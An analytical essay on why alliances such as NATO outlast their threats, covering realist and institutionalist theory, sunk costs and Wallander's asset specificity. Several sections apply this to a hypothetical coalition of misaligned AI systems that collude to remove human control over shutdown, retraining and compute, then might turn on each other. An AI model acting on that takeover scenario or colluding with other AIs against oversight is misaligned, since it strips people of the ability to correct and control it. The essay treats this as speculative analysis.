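# Institutional Assets and Sunk Costs as Reasons Alliances Outlast Their Threats, and Whether They Would Hold an AI Coalition Together

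## Why allies are expected to part once their common enemy is gone

An alliance is an agreement between independent parties to cooperate against a threat, with or without a standing organisation. Most known alliances have been between states, and international relations scholars have long debated what happens to them when the threat disappears. Realists expect the members to drift apart and become rivals again. Institutionalists expect an alliance with headquarters, procedures and joint forces to last longer, because these would be expensive for its members to replace. The two schools disagree most about the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which twelve states founded in 1949 with the Soviet Union in mind and which has outlived it by decades.

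Suppose several AI systems with different goals had together taken power from humanity. Would their shared data centres, networks and code keep them from turning on one another? Few writers have addressed this speculative question, so an answer has to start from what scholars know about states.

### Alliance, common threat, institutionalisation

Scholars define "alliance" differently. Duffield's survey of the field, *Alliances* (2012), contrasts two kinds of definition. Stephen Walt's 1987 study counted any formal or informal security cooperation between sovereign states. Glenn Snyder counted only formal associations for the use or non-use of military force against states outside them, and added that their main purpose is to pool strength against a common enemy, not to protect members from each other. Duffield prefers the stricter kind because the looser one blurs alliances with collective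 security arrangements, in which states promise to keep the peace among themselves. A workable definition for parties that are not states keeps Snyder's outside enemy but requires neither a treaty nor military force. If an alliance is defined by its outside enemy, peace among its members is a by-product, although Duffield notes that states have also used alliances to watch and restrain their partners.

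A common threat is an actor that each member of an alliance believes is able, and perhaps willing, to do that member serious harm. In Walt's analysis, how threatening a state is depends on its total power, its proximity, its offensive capabilities and how aggressive its intentions appear. A state can therefore become less threatening without losing power.

Institutionalisation is the degree to which an alliance has standing rules, bodies, staffs and joint forces beyond its founding promise. NATO began with very little of it. The treaty provided for a council and a defence committee, and the members added a council in permanent session, an international staff under a secretary general and an integrated military command only after the Korean War broke out in 1950. Duffield finds a permanent bureaucracy in the founding agreements of 41 out of 263 defensive alliances between 1815 and 2003, and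 36 of those 41 date from after the Second World War. Alliances have also come to last longer, averaging 8.7 years from 1815 to 1865 and 17.7 years from 1945 to 1995. These figures do not establish that institutions made alliances last longer, because the Cold War threat itself lasted four decades and the data on bureaucracies cover only founding agreements, which leaves out NATO's later growth.

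### The realist expectation

Realists explain what states do mainly by how power is distributed among them and by the lack of a higher authority to enforce their promises. Their argument for expecting a victorious alliance to break up has three steps.

States ally to pool power that they lack alone. An ally gives up some freedom of action and comes to depend on others, so a state joins an alliance only when arming itself would not suffice or would be a greater burden. According to balance-of-power theory, a much stronger state is dangerous enough for its power alone to make weaker ones combine. Walt amended this theory because it did not fit the Cold War. By many measures the American alliances were stronger than the Soviet ones, yet France, West Germany, Japan and Britain had sided with the stronger party against the nearer and more hostile one. His version, balance-of-threat theory, also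 changes when allies should be expected to part. An alliance held together by unbalanced power should last until the rival declines or one member grows strong enough to frighten the rest, whereas a change in the rival's intentions can be enough to end an alliance held together by perceived threat.

Each ally also remains a possible danger to the others. The realist Kenneth Waltz, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism*, argues that without an authority above it, "a state cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy". Mearsheimer's *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War* (1990) argues that when security is scarce, a state worries about who will gain more from any bargain, because the partner may turn its gains into military strength and use that strength against it later. A common enemy reduces this worry. During the Cold War, each Western democracy had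 an interest in seeing its partners grow powerful, because their added power helped deter the Soviet Union.

Once the enemy is gone, allies still carry the burdens of membership without its main benefit, and they again have reason to worry about a partner's strength. Mearsheimer called the Soviet threat the glue of NATO and expected both NATO and the Warsaw Pact, its Soviet-led counterpart, to dissolve if the Cold War was really over. He thought West Europeans would then go back to regarding each other with suspicion. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), recalls that he too had expected NATO to dwindle and eventually disappear. Walt (1997), in *Why alliances endure or collapse*, argues that alliances also fail when members find other means of protecting themselves or begin to doubt that their partners are reliable.

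Some well-known cases support the realists. In his 1995 essay *Is There Life After Victory*, Joffe observes that the coalition that defeated Imperial Germany in 1918 had lapsed by 1920. The Soviet-American partnership of the Second World War lasted only a few months after the victory of 1945. Joffe also cites the league against Napoleon, which had broken up by 1822 at the latest.

An essayist chose these three cases to make a point. The broader counts in Duffield look even worse for alliances. Only two of the alliances that existed before the First World War survived it, and only five of those formed before the Second World War lasted to its end. These counts are good evidence that great wars destroy alliances. They are much weaker evidence that victory does, because they mix winners with losers and include alliances that ended when a member was conquered or changed its regime.

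Waltz has a better argument for the importance of threat. The Triple Alliance and the Triple Entente, the opposing blocs before 1914, had hardly any institutions, but both lasted because their core members saw a pressing danger outside. A threat can thus hold an alliance together without headquarters or staffs. But we can't tell from these blocs whether headquarters and staffs can hold an alliance together without a threat.

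### The institutionalist reply

Institutionalists point to three things an alliance may have developed by the time its enemy disappears that can help it last. The first is a stock of rules, procedures and joint bodies. Wallander (2000) explains in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* that these are harder to create than to maintain, so governments that still have a use for them may do better to keep them than to start again. She adds that this alone cannot explain why some institutions, such as the Warsaw Pact, still ended, and in her own theory persistence depends on whether the assets suit the members' new problems. The second is military integration, which makes leaving hard because a state whose forces work under a joint command struggles, at least for some years, to act without its partners. The third is a staff with an interest in keeping its organisation alive, a motive that McCalla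 (1996) takes from the study of organisations in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*. Walt partly agrees, holding that a high degree of institutionalisation can help an alliance last, as can strong leadership and a sense of shared identity.

NATO's record after 1990 contradicted the realist forecasts. By 2012, according to Duffield, it had added twelve members and commanded combat operations in Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Libya. Waltz replied that NATO had survived because the United States wanted to keep its grip on European defence policy, and that realists had gone wrong only in underestimating "America's folly". But if a sufficiently strong member can keep an alliance going after the threat has gone, realists cannot predict the alliance's end from the loss of the threat alone. They also need a premise about what the strongest member wants.

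NATO is also not a clean test of the institutionalist view, because its enemy never quite disappeared. Russia kept the largest nuclear arsenal on the continent, and its intentions remained uncertain. Duffield lists this remaining threat among the reasons NATO has lasted.

### Four things that "persistence" can mean

Part of the disagreement over NATO comes from the word "persist", which can mean at least four things: the treaty stays in force, the organisation keeps running, the members go on cooperating, or the members simply don't fight each other. An alliance can achieve some of these without the rest.

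Leaving a treaty in place takes little effort, and some of the scholars who forecast NATO's decline allowed that it might survive on paper while losing all effect. An organisation can also keep running while its members fail to agree on anything important. In 1995 Joffe reported that NATO's headquarters, training and manoeuvres were all intact, but in the same essay he described an alliance whose members could not agree on a policy for the war in Bosnia. Waltz gives the earlier example of July 1990, when NATO announced that it would work out new force plans and its major European members announced large cuts of their own before the month was over, without waiting for the plans.

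Peace among the members varies independently of the other three. Greeks and Turks fought on Cyprus in the summer of 1974, when Greece and Turkey both belonged to NATO, the organisation was running and the common enemy was still there. Mearsheimer puts the number killed at between 1,500 and 5,000. The Soviet-American partnership, by contrast, collapsed within months of victory, yet the two former allies never fought a general war against each other. Mearsheimer credits that long peace to there being only two great powers, their rough military equality and their nuclear weapons. None of these was an institution left over from their partnership.

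Mearsheimer's explanation for peace in Europe after 1990 also has little to do with institutions as such. In *Why Is Europe Peaceful Today* (2010), he concedes that he had expected American troops to go home and rivalry among the European powers to follow, but the troops stayed. He credits the peace to their presence. He argues that the United States acts as a night watchman, and that no two NATO members are likely to fight because it would not tolerate a war between them. He admits that only an American withdrawal would show whether Europeans would keep the peace unaided. This also counts against the institutionalists. NATO is the best-known alliance to outlive its threat, but both the organisation and its dominant member stayed, so an observer cannot easily tell which of them kept the members from fighting.

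The question about AI systems concerns the fourth outcome. If one system were about to destroy another, it would matter little whether their agreement was still formally in force, or even whether they still ran a joint data centre.

### The same question about AI systems

An AI system is misaligned when the goals that guide its behaviour differ from those its developers and users intended. A misaligned system may still plan and act very competently towards its own goals. An AI coalition is two or more AI systems with different goals that cooperate against humans. A thousand copies of one system that all worked towards the same state of the world would be closer to a single party than to a coalition, unless each copy's goal was about itself, such as its own continued operation.

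The following scenario applies these theories to AI systems by analogy, since none of the alliance scholars discussed so far had machines in mind. People can switch an AI system off, retrain it or cut its access to compute (the chips, data centres and power it runs on). That control is a threat to a misaligned system in Walt's sense, because humans have both the means and a reason to stop it. Two systems with conflicting goals would still share an interest in removing that control, and neither might be able to do so alone. One might already operate inside a company that owns large data centres, while the other might be better at breaking into networks. Each would then have reason to help the other and even to want it stronger, much as the Western democracies wanted their partners strong while the Soviet Union opposed them.

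Victory would remove those reasons. The systems would hold the compute, factories and energy that humans had controlled, each would have a use for all of it in pursuing its own goal, and no court or government would have authority over them. A breakup after victory, as the term is used here, occurs when at least one system attacks, disables or rewrites another, or seizes what it runs on. Dividing the resources and parting peacefully would end the alliance but would not count as a breakup.

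The comparison with states is imperfect, partly because a coalition formed to overthrow human control would be an offensive alliance, and history offers few examples of those. Duffield finds only 14 purely offensive alliances in a set of 277. All 14 date from the nineteenth century, and only four lasted more than two years. This record suggests that an AI coalition might also be short-lived, but an alliance with one limited aim may end quickly because it has achieved that aim, and a quick end does not show that the partners then fought.

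The other difference is how complete the victory is. If the systems disempowered humans but left many of them alive and able to recover, the survivors might give the coalition's members a reason to stay together, as Russia did for NATO after 1991. If no remaining humans could threaten the systems, that reason would be gone, and only the systems' relations with each other or what they held in common could still restrain them.

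## Sunk costs and the price of replacing an institution

A sunk cost is a past expense that nobody can recover. Institutionalists sometimes cite the sunk costs of founding an alliance to explain why it continues after its enemy has gone. They mean that the members still have the headquarters, plans and procedures they paid for, and would have to pay again to replace them. This is different from the mistake of carrying on just because one has already spent a great deal. Even a state or AI system that calculates its interests coldly, and so doesn't make that mistake, would have reason to avoid paying twice.

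### Continuing because one has paid

Economists hold that a decision should depend only on costs it can still change. Steele (1996) explains that this follows from the idea of opportunity cost: the cost of an action is whatever one gives up by taking it, which cannot include money already spent. Steele defends the doctrine against the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought it untenable.

People often fail to reason this way. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes two friends with tickets to a football game on the day of a blizzard. One won his ticket and would rather stay home. The other paid twelve dollars for his and insists on going so as not to waste the money, although it is gone whether or not he goes.

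Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment at a university theatre. The ticket seller randomly charged season-ticket buyers the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against about 3.3 in each discount group. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. In a questionnaire study, students imagined running a company developing a radar-invisible plane when a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students told that the company had already spent 90% of its $10 million budget, 41 said they would spend the rest to finish the plane. Of 60 told that it had spent nothing on such a plane and had $1 million left for research, only 10 said they would spend the money on one.

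Politicians use the same reasoning in public. In 1981 two American senators defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, by arguing that stopping it would waste the money already invested, which one of them put at $1.1 billion. Arkes and Blumer allow that the senators may have had other motives. Finishing the canal might also have been worthwhile if so little work remained that the finished waterway would be worth more than the cost of completing it. That judgment would depend on estimates of the remaining cost and future traffic, and the $1.1 billion already spent would be irrelevant to it.

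More recent tests have found a weaker and less consistent effect. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three of Arkes's later studies with 659 online participants. They found the effect in two of the scenarios, though smaller than in the original, but not in the third. The effect may also depend on whether people have lost time or money. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, replicated an earlier finding that people respond differently to the two. In the original study, lost time had the weaker effect. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* adds that researchers have rarely checked whether different scenarios measure the same tendency.

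This evidence only weakly supports a theory about alliances. Most of it comes from individuals answering hypothetical questions, and in the one field experiment described here, the sunk-cost effect faded before the season ended. Some governments may well stay in an alliance because leaving would look like admitting their investment was wasted, but it would be surprising if that alone kept a dozen of them together for decades.

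### What the spending left behind

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe set out the rational argument in *Constructing Social Theories* (1968), in a discussion of how past causes can continue to shape present behaviour. Like the economists, he started from the premise that past expenses should not affect a rational decision. But past action sometimes leaves a resource that is still useful. If that resource makes the old way of doing things cheaper, and no new way is better enough to justify discarding it, people will tend to keep doing things the old way.

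Stinchcombe applied the term "sunk cost" to the surviving resource itself, which invites confusion with the sunk cost fallacy. It is clearer to use "sunk cost" for the expense and "institutional asset" for what it left behind: a norm, rule, procedure, body or facility that makes cooperation among members cheaper or more effective. An asset's replacement cost is what it would cost today to rebuild what the asset already provides. If the members had received their institution as a gift, the fallacy would not apply, because nobody had paid for it, but the rational argument for keeping it would be just as strong.

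Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) brought Stinchcombe's argument into the study of international relations. Keohane applied it to international regimes, the sets of principles, rules and procedures that governments come to expect each other to follow in a field such as trade or money. He argued that the regimes founded under American leadership after 1945 survived the decline of American dominance in the 1970s because regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Governments that want to cooperate have to find out what the others intend, negotiate terms and watch for cheating, which is costly when no higher authority enforces promises. A regime reduces these costs, but governments have to bear them in full while they are setting it up. Keohane points out that if regimes cost nothing to build, there would be little point in having them, because governments could make a new agreement whenever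 a problem arose.

An existing regime also improves with use. Officials get to know their counterparts in other capitals, sometimes well enough to see each other's confidential papers, and each government gets better at predicting what the others will do. Keohane compares this with the economist Oliver Williamson's 1965 model of an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. In the model, sellers cooperate more readily when they communicate and when they have cooperated before. They can settle into either close cooperation or open competition. Competitors start to cooperate only when conditions become very favourable, but they then continue under conditions that would never have brought them together.

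Members may therefore find an institution harder to build a second time. Keohane observes that creating a regime may take a dominant state or a sudden, severe crisis. The Korean War was such a crisis for NATO. Once an enemy is gone, its opponents no longer face the pressure that made them willing to pay for joint institutions and accept terms they disliked. The political scientist Pierson (2000) gives another reason replacement becomes harder. Some arrangements bring increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes the next step on it more attractive, so the cost of switching to an alternative can rise markedly over time.

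The monetary and trade organisations that Keohane studied are good evidence that institutions can survive the decline of the power that founded them. They are weaker evidence about alliances that have defeated their enemies, because those alliances may also have lost their purpose. The organisations still had a purpose in 1984, since governments still wanted to trade and exchange currencies.

### Keeping or replacing: a worked example

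Suppose an alliance's members discount the future at 5% a year, so a benefit of 1 every year forever is worth 1/0.05 = 20 today. Their old institution yields 6 a year and costs 4 a year to run, for a net benefit of 2 a year, worth 40 today. A better institution would yield 9 a year and cost 2 a year to run, for a net benefit of 7 a year, worth 140 today before the cost of building it.

The new institution is better by 140 − 40 = 100, so the members gain by switching only if they can build it for less than 100. If it would cost 120, they do better to keep the old one, even though it is worse in every respect. The original cost of the old institution, whether 10 or 1,000, does not affect this choice.

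In general, let B and R be the yearly benefit and running cost of the old institution, B′ and R′ those of the new one, r the discount rate and F the cost of building. Switching pays when

F < [(B′ − R′) − (B − R)] / r.

A higher discount rate greatly reduces what members will pay to replace an institution. At 10% the two institutions are worth 20 and 70, so the members will pay at most 50 for the change. A shorter period of expected use also reduces it. If members expect to need an institution for only ten more years, the improvement of 5 a year is worth about 39 at the original rate of 5%. Members who are unsure of their common future may therefore keep a poor institution because they doubt that a better one would be used long enough to recover its cost.

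All this assumes that the members still want what the institution does. They can also close it without replacing it. If the yearly benefit falls from 6 to 3 while the running cost stays at 4, the institution loses 1 a year and is worth −20. The members should then close it, however high the replacement cost, because they don't want a replacement. Realists expect the benefit of an alliance to fall steeply once the enemy is gone, and a high replacement cost does not by itself refute their argument.

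The running costs of an alliance go beyond its headquarters budget. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) also count joint planning, lost freedom of action, and the possibility of having to fight for an ally. Like the economists, they assume that leaders ignore the expense of founding the alliance and compare its future benefits with its future costs. Under that assumption, the defeat of an enemy reduces both. Members no longer benefit from protection against that enemy, but they also no longer risk having to fight it on an ally's behalf, so the alliance can be worth keeping for smaller benefits than before.

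### When the threat may return

Members may even have reason to keep an institution that costs more than it yields, if they might need it again. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, analysed a similar problem for a firm whose selling price fluctuates unpredictably. The firm must pay to enter the market and pay again to leave it, but it can delay either move. Because it would regret moving if the price then reversed, it waits longer to enter or leave than a simple comparison of price and cost would suggest.

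Dixit's solution is a pair of trigger prices. The firm enters at a price higher than its variable cost (the cost of producing each unit) plus the interest on the cost of entry, and leaves at a price lower than the variable cost minus the interest on the cost of exit. If the variable cost is 10, entry costs 20, exit costs 10 and the interest rate is 5%, the firm will not enter until the price is above 11 and will not leave until it is below 9.5. At a price of 9.8, an established firm stays and takes a small loss on each unit, but no new firm enters. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that remains after its cause has gone. Dixit found that it can be considerable even when the sunk costs are small. Real firms seem to behave this way. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, notes that they stay in business for long periods while making operating losses.

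If the level of threat takes the place of the price, the same reasoning applies to an alliance. Governments may sensibly keep an alliance that none of them would found today. A much simpler calculation than Dixit's is enough to show when. Suppose the members can idle the alliance at a cost of c a year, leaving its staff and plans in place without any present use for them. Building it again from nothing would cost K, and in any year the threat returns with probability p. Keeping the alliance for another year costs c. Closing it saves c but brings a chance p of having to pay K, which is an expected cost of pK. Keeping it pays when

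c < pK.

With c = 2 and K = 100, the threshold is a 2% chance each year that the threat returns, or about one return in fifty years. Members who put the chance at 3% should keep the alliance idling, and those who put it at 1% should close it. The discount rate doesn't affect the threshold here because the yearly cost and the yearly risk both continue until the threat returns.

The rule leaves out the harm an enemy could do while the members were rebuilding. If they expected to lose another 100 in that time, the total loss from being caught without an alliance would be 200 and the threshold would fall to 1%. How much this matters depends on how long rebuilding takes, which could be very different for AI systems than for governments.

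If the members have destroyed the threat for good, this reason disappears. With p at zero, pK is also zero, and even the smallest yearly cost is too much unless the institution would be useful against some other danger. So it matters how the threat ended. An enemy that has only changed its intentions can change them back, and one that has lost a war may rearm. After 1991, NATO's members could regard the alliance as insurance worth its yearly cost even if they thought Russian hostility was unlikely to return.

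Sunk costs combined with uncertainty do not always produce inertia. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm with a research project whose outcome it cannot predict. The firm may drop the project quickly as its profitability declines, sometimes while it could still expect to make money. The comparison is limited, because a standing alliance is more like an established business than a research project.

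### Agreeing on a replacement

The worked example treats the members as a single buyer deciding whether to pay for a new institution, but real members have to agree on one. Wallander points out that members who abandon their institution will compete over the terms of its successor, and may fail to agree and end up with something worse. Every member of an alliance might want to reform its command structure, for example, but each might want a different officer in charge. Keohane similarly observes that regimes can persist even when all the members would prefer a somewhat different set of rules. An imperfect regime only has to be better than any politically feasible replacement, and there may be few of those.

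To add this risk to the example, suppose the better institution would cost 80 to build. It is then worth 60 after that expense, against 40 for the old one, so switching would leave the members 20 better off. Now suppose they have to dissolve the old institution first, and that the talks on the new one fail with probability q and leave them with nothing. Switching is then worth (1 − q) × 60 on average. This is less than 40 when q is greater than one third, so a moderate chance of failure is enough to make the members keep the old institution.

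Members can avoid most of this risk by leaving the old arrangement in force while they negotiate, and many do something similar. Of the 304 two-member alliances from 1816 to 1989 that Leeds and Savun studied, 25% ended because the parties agreed to replace them with a new agreement that had different obligations. Another 34% ended in violation of the agreement, 16% had served their purpose and were not renewed, and 11% ended because an outside power conquered a member. The risk of failed bargaining is therefore a stronger reason against abandoning an alliance than against reforming it. It should also matter more in a large alliance with many joint bodies than in a treaty between two states, where there is less to rebuild and only one partner to persuade.

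A government that leaves may also suffer in other ways. Keohane argues that governments belong to many regimes at once, so partners they let down in one may retaliate in another or trust them less in future. If each regime stood alone, he argues, governments would leave as soon as membership served them worse than some feasible alternative. He puts little weight on formal retaliation, which also harms the state that carries it out. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had rules permitting it, but by 1984 members had invoked them only once, without effect. He thinks reputation is a better safeguard, because the government that broke the rules bears all the harm from a bad one. But reputation protects an agreement only while members expect to need each other's cooperation again.

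### Two objections

Wallander objects that the argument is too easy to fit to events afterwards. Correctly stated, the argument is that members will keep an institution when its future value to them, minus running costs, is greater than the value of a new one, minus the costs of building and running it. Nobody publishes these values, so an observer who sees an alliance survive can always conclude that its members must have found it worth preserving, and would have concluded the opposite if it had ended. Budgets give some idea of the running costs, but the cost of building a replacement remains a guess because usually nobody tries to build one. The worked examples make the logic clear but do not remove this difficulty, since an observer could always choose other numbers that gave the observed result.

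The argument is still testable in part. It implies that alliances should become more likely to end when the benefits they were founded for decline, and Leeds and Savun found this pattern. Members were more likely to end an alliance early if the outside threat had fallen since its founding, or if their power or internal politics had changed. However, this result also fits the realist view, and it does not show how much heavy institutions protect an alliance from ending, because few alliances in the period had such institutions.

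The other objection is to a cruder version of the argument, in which members keep any institution that was expensive to create. The end of the Warsaw Pact refutes that version. The objection does not apply to the careful version, which allows members to close an institution they no longer need. But the careful version then depends on how much the institution is still worth to its members once the threat has gone, and it does not explain this.

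## General and specific assets

Wallander (2000) tries to explain which of an alliance's institutions its members will still want when the enemy has gone. In her theory, members have no reason to keep an asset that is useful only against the old enemy, but they may well keep one that helps with many tasks or stops them from fearing each other.

### Asset specificity

The idea of asset specificity comes from the economist Oliver Williamson, who studied why firms make some components themselves and buy others. According to *The Logic of Economic Organization* (Williamson 1988), an asset is more specific the more productive value it would lose if moved to other uses or users.

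*Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein 2009) gives the example of Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its capacity in 1919 to make car bodies for General Motors. Car bodies had no open market, so if General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched the new capacity to another carmaker quickly or without cost. *Transaction cost economics* (Williamson 2009) describes the general pattern. A buyer may start with many possible suppliers, but once one of them has invested heavily in serving that buyer, neither can easily replace the other.

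Wallander applies this to alliances, treating an asset as specific to the degree that it is "sunk" in a particular relationship or for a particular purpose. She compares the bases and aircraft carriers that the United States used to keep naval power in the western Pacific. The bases could not be moved and depended on particular host countries. After the Cold War, they would be worth keeping only if the United States faced a new problem in the region, such as China. The carriers were a more general asset because they could sail to other regions, work with other allies and carry out other missions.

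Alliances build specific assets because these usually do their intended job better than general ones. An alliance that has adapted closely to one enemy may therefore be very effective while that enemy exists but have little to offer its members afterwards.

### The three classes

Wallander's first class is general assets, which are useful for many tasks. Some give members information about each other's forces and plans. Others are what any organisation needs to discuss a problem, reach a decision and carry it out. NATO's general assets included the North Atlantic Council, where the members' representatives meet, and the civilian staff that serves it. They also included the integrated command at Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), which the members set up in 1951, and shared systems for logistics, reinforcement and air defence. She also counts interoperability, the ability of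 the members' equipment and procedures to work together.

Threat-specific assets are useful only against the enemy they were built to counter. Wallander's examples from NATO include the promise of collective defence in Article 5 of the treaty and the strategy of flexible response, under which NATO kept large numbers of shorter-range nuclear weapons in Europe. The weapons were meant to convince Soviet leaders that a conventional war might escalate until the United States used its long-range nuclear weapons. She also lists the large allied armies in West Germany, positioned to fight an invasion from its first hours, and their high readiness, which partly made up for the enemy's advantage in numbers.

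Her remaining class covers assets for dealing with "instability and mistrust". A state can be in danger even if nobody plans to attack it. Its neighbours may misread its defensive preparations and arm in response, or a war nearby may spread or drive refugees across its border. Counterthreats do not help much with such problems, so states need ways to reassure each other, settle disputes and limit what each can do alone. NATO's assets of this kind included multinational command, joint defence policy and civilian, democratic control of the armed forces. Those that reassure members about each other are the mistrust-specific assets, and they matter most to whether allies will turn on one another.

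West Germany is the clearest example. By the early 1950s NATO could not field enough conventional forces without German soldiers, but other Europeans feared that a rearmed Germany might become as great a danger as the Soviet Union. The members admitted West Germany in 1955 as a sovereign state with the right to arm, on condition that it did not create a general staff. In effect, this put its forces under NATO's supreme commander in Europe. The Soviet threat was the reason for rearming West Germany, but the restriction on its forces dealt with its neighbours' fear of Germany, a fear that might well have outlasted the Soviet Union.

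Wallander also credits NATO with helping to keep the disputes between Greece and Turkey from becoming a full-scale war. Membership may have helped contain the conflict, but it did not prevent the fighting on Cyprus in 1974.

### What the theory predicts

An alliance whose assets are all specific to one threat should end when that threat does. An alliance that also has assets for dealing with instability and mistrust should be able to adapt, and general assets should make adapting easier. Wallander's argument goes further than earlier institutionalist accounts such as McCalla's, which emphasised how institutionalised NATO was. In Wallander's view, even a heavily institutionalised alliance can collapse if it has the wrong kinds of asset.

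She derives three predictions about NATO after 1990 and names a finding that would count against each.

| NATO's assets | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-specific | NATO sheds them | NATO survives by turning them to new problems |
| General | Members shift them to new problems | Members cannot put them to use on new problems |
| For instability and mistrust | NATO's adaptations build on them | NATO's adaptations do not build on them |

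Wallander already knew that NATO had lasted through the 1990s, so these are predictions about how it survived. They cannot show that someone applying the theory in 1990 would have forecast NATO's survival.

### How NATO changed

Wallander tested the predictions against NATO documents and interviews with fifteen American officials and one analyst who had worked closely on NATO policy. The officials came from the Defense Department, the State Department and the National Security Council, and had worked on different aspects of NATO's adaptation between 1991 and 1999.

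NATO gave up much of what it had built against the Soviet Union. The United States reduced its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and the European members cut their forces by more than 500,000. NATO also removed 80% of its shorter-range nuclear weapons. In 1990 it kept 70–90% of its units ready to move within two days, but by 1999 it kept only 35–60% ready to move within thirty days.

These cuts fit the first prediction, but they are weak evidence for Wallander's theory over its rivals, because realists also expect states to cut their forces when a threat recedes. Waltz cited the cuts that European members announced in 1990 as a sign that NATO was losing its importance.

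Bosnia was a better test, because NATO had to do something it had not prepared for. When war broke out there in 1992, the alliance had planned and trained only to defend its members, and many of its soldiers and politicians were reluctant to do anything else. In 1993 it nevertheless began enforcing a United Nations embargo at sea and conducting air operations, and after the peace agreement of November 1995 it sent a peacekeeping force.

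That force relied heavily on what NATO already had. Its headquarters came from NATO's existing rapid reaction corps, and when the first troops rotated out, NATO assigned their replacements to national sectors, as it had done in West Germany. NATO also used its usual procedure to decide to send the force, in which a member raises a possible mission in the council, the council asks the Military Committee for a plan, and the governments debate the plan and decide. The officials involved in those decisions all pointed to the integrated command when asked which Cold War practices lay behind NATO's adaptation.

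General assets were not enough, however. NATO also needed lighter, more mobile forces trained in peacekeeping, and it had to create most of them. In 1994 it approved the combined joint task force, a mobile headquarters that it could assemble for a particular mission. It also cut its command headquarters from 65 to 20.

The cut in headquarters is harder to fit into the theory than the cut in troops. Wallander lists the integrated command among NATO's general assets, which members should want to keep, yet they closed more than two thirds of its headquarters. She attributes this to the move away from Cold War deployments. Perhaps the command system was general while many of its headquarters were threat-specific. But then an observer would have to classify each part of the command separately.

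### A mundane general asset

The officials also stressed NATO's everyday routines, such as the silence procedure. The secretary general's office sends a proposal to all the members' permanent representatives and tells them that it will go ahead unless one of them objects. Over the years governments have become unwilling to "break silence", so these proposals tend to pass.

The procedure makes agreement the default. A government with mild doubts must either let the proposal through or be the one that blocks it, and it will often decide that its doubts don't justify blocking. Since nothing in the procedure is specific to the Soviet Union, NATO could use it just as easily for a decision about Bosnia.

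NATO's silence procedure also shows why some institutions are hard to replace. A new organisation could quickly copy the written rule, but its members would not yet share the reluctance to break silence that NATO's members acquired over years of working together.

Agreement of this kind can be shallow. *NATO's Dilemma*, a short article in Inquiries Journal that applies Wallander's terms to the war in Afghanistan, criticizes the strategy papers for the NATO-led force there as mostly "consensus documents". They did not spell out what each member should contribute. When a procedure makes it awkward to object, members can agree to a decision without supplying the troops to carry it out.

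### Extending old practices to new partners

After 1991 many former Soviet allies wanted closer ties with NATO. The alliance first offered them a consultative council, but it had no military component, and NATO members still settled policy among themselves before presenting it to the council. In 1994 NATO added the Partnership for Peace, a set of agreements with individual countries on joint planning, training, exercises and peacekeeping.

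The new programme drew on NATO's existing practices. NATO had long held joint exercises for its members, and now opened them to partners, who at first only watched, then took part and eventually helped to plan them. NATO also based the partners' planning process on its own. SHAPE was at first unwilling to share its technical standards, which it had kept secret for forty years from the countries now joining the programme. It gave way because exercises would fail without them. Two countries could not refuel together, for example, if one's fuel hoses did not fit the other's nozzles. When partners joined NATO's force in Kosovo in 1999, they already knew the procedures they needed.

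Partnership for Peace supports the second prediction, because planning, exercises and common standards proved useful to countries outside the alliance. It also gives some support to the third. Members had used joint military work to reassure each other, and NATO hoped it would also reassure its former enemies. Multinational command took on a new purpose too. One defence official said it expressed political solidarity, which mattered more in operations like Bosnia because their legitimacy was open to question.

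The evidence from NATO's enlargement is less clear. Some officials said that NATO was following the example of West Germany's entry in 1955 when it admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. Others saw no direct link, because West Germany had been a defeated country that its neighbours feared, which was not true of the new members. One official involved in the decisions told Wallander that the answer depended on whom she asked.

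### How much the NATO case can show

Wallander acknowledges that NATO is a single case with a single outcome. Its survival with general assets does not show that it would have ended without them. Testing that would require a comparison with alliances that had different assets or outcomes, which she recommends as the next step.

Her choice of witnesses is another weakness. Officials who spent years adapting NATO know its routines well, but they may overrate the importance of their own work. They were also all American, which left them poorly placed to judge how much the alliance owed to American pressure. French or Turkish officials might have given a different account.

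The timing is a bigger problem for the theory. Wallander reports that, according to the officials, NATO survived the early 1990s through inertia and a general feeling that it must not disappear, backed by American leadership, rather than by adapting. It did not have to find new work until around 1993. By then the Soviet Union had been gone for more than a year, and NATO had come through the period in which realists would most expect an alliance to fail. The assets can therefore explain what NATO did after that period better than they explain why it survived.

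Her reply is that the assets were part of the reason for America's commitment. An official recalled that the United States wanted to build on existing institutions, such as the integrated command, because they had taken so long to create. Members also feared that without NATO they would go back to purely national defence policies. These motives fit her theory well, but there were others that do not depend on it, such as American worry that Russia might become a threat again. The interviews do not show how much each motive mattered.

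She also argues that American power cannot explain the wider pattern. In the 1990s the European Union grew despite American indifference, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe grew with little American help. These cases show that European institutions could grow without American backing, but neither was a military alliance that depended on American forces. One of her sources conceded that the US Air Force did 85% of the work in the Kosovo mission.

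Her theory also risks the circularity she criticised in the sunk-cost argument. If an observer calls an asset general because members later found a new use for it, the theory cannot be proved wrong. Williamson recalls that economists once made the same mistake with transaction costs, the costs of arranging and enforcing deals, by using them after the fact to explain almost anything. Economists have not fully solved the problem for asset specificity either. *The many faces of asset specificity*, a review of the research, finds that scholars have measured it in inconsistent and rather ad hoc ways.

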